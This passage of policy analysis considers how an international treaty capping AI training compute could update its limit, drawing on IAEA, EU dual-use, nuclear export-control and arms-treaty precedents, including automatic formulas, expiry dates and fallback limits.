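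Experts could move faster than diplomats, but the nuclear system has mostly limited them to giving advice. The provisional significant quantities of 1977 became permanent largely because nobody had a duty to replace them. Where IAEA staff do have discretion, as in tailoring inspections to each country, some governments, including Russia, have questioned whether they use it fairly. The EU's procedure is a reasonable compromise because an official body makes the change and politicians have a fixed time to stop it. Rival countries would find this harder to copy, since they would first have to agree on who appoints the experts and how many objections are enough to block a change.

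The treaty could revise its limit without a meeting by using an automatic formula, such as dividing the limit by three every year. The American computer controls of the 1990s offer some support for this, because their fixed threshold for inspections soon went out of date. They also show the risk of choosing a poor formula, since their main limit followed the market and soon controlled very little.

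Any formula for compute would also have to guess the rate of progress. If the treaty assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate were tenfold, the limit would be about 37 times too high after three years. If the true rate were only 1.5-fold, it would be eight times too low. These are large errors, but a fixed limit would be 1,000 times too high in the first case. Under the NSG's rules, the old figure stands when the parties can't agree, which for compute means a looser control every month. With an automatic cut, the limit would tighten during a deadlock, and a government that wanted to keep it unchanged would have to persuade the others.

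Expiry dates also force a decision, with more at stake because the agreement can lapse. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so its parties had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. The deadline helped states without nuclear weapons obtain commitments on disarmament, and the same conference endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. The parties gave up that leverage when they extended the treaty indefinitely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

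An expiry date can also become a formality. The Commission's power over the dual-use list had an initial term of five years from September 2021 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The law required the Commission to report on the power nine months before the term ended. The Commission issued the report on 24 July 2026, about seven weeks before the term ended, and concluded in a few lines that the power should continue.

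A compute treaty would be safer if its compute limit could expire while the treaty itself stayed in force. If the parties failed to renew a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a year, a lower limit already written into the annex could replace it. That would create a deadline like the NPT's in 1995 without the risk of ending up with no limit at all, as with New START.
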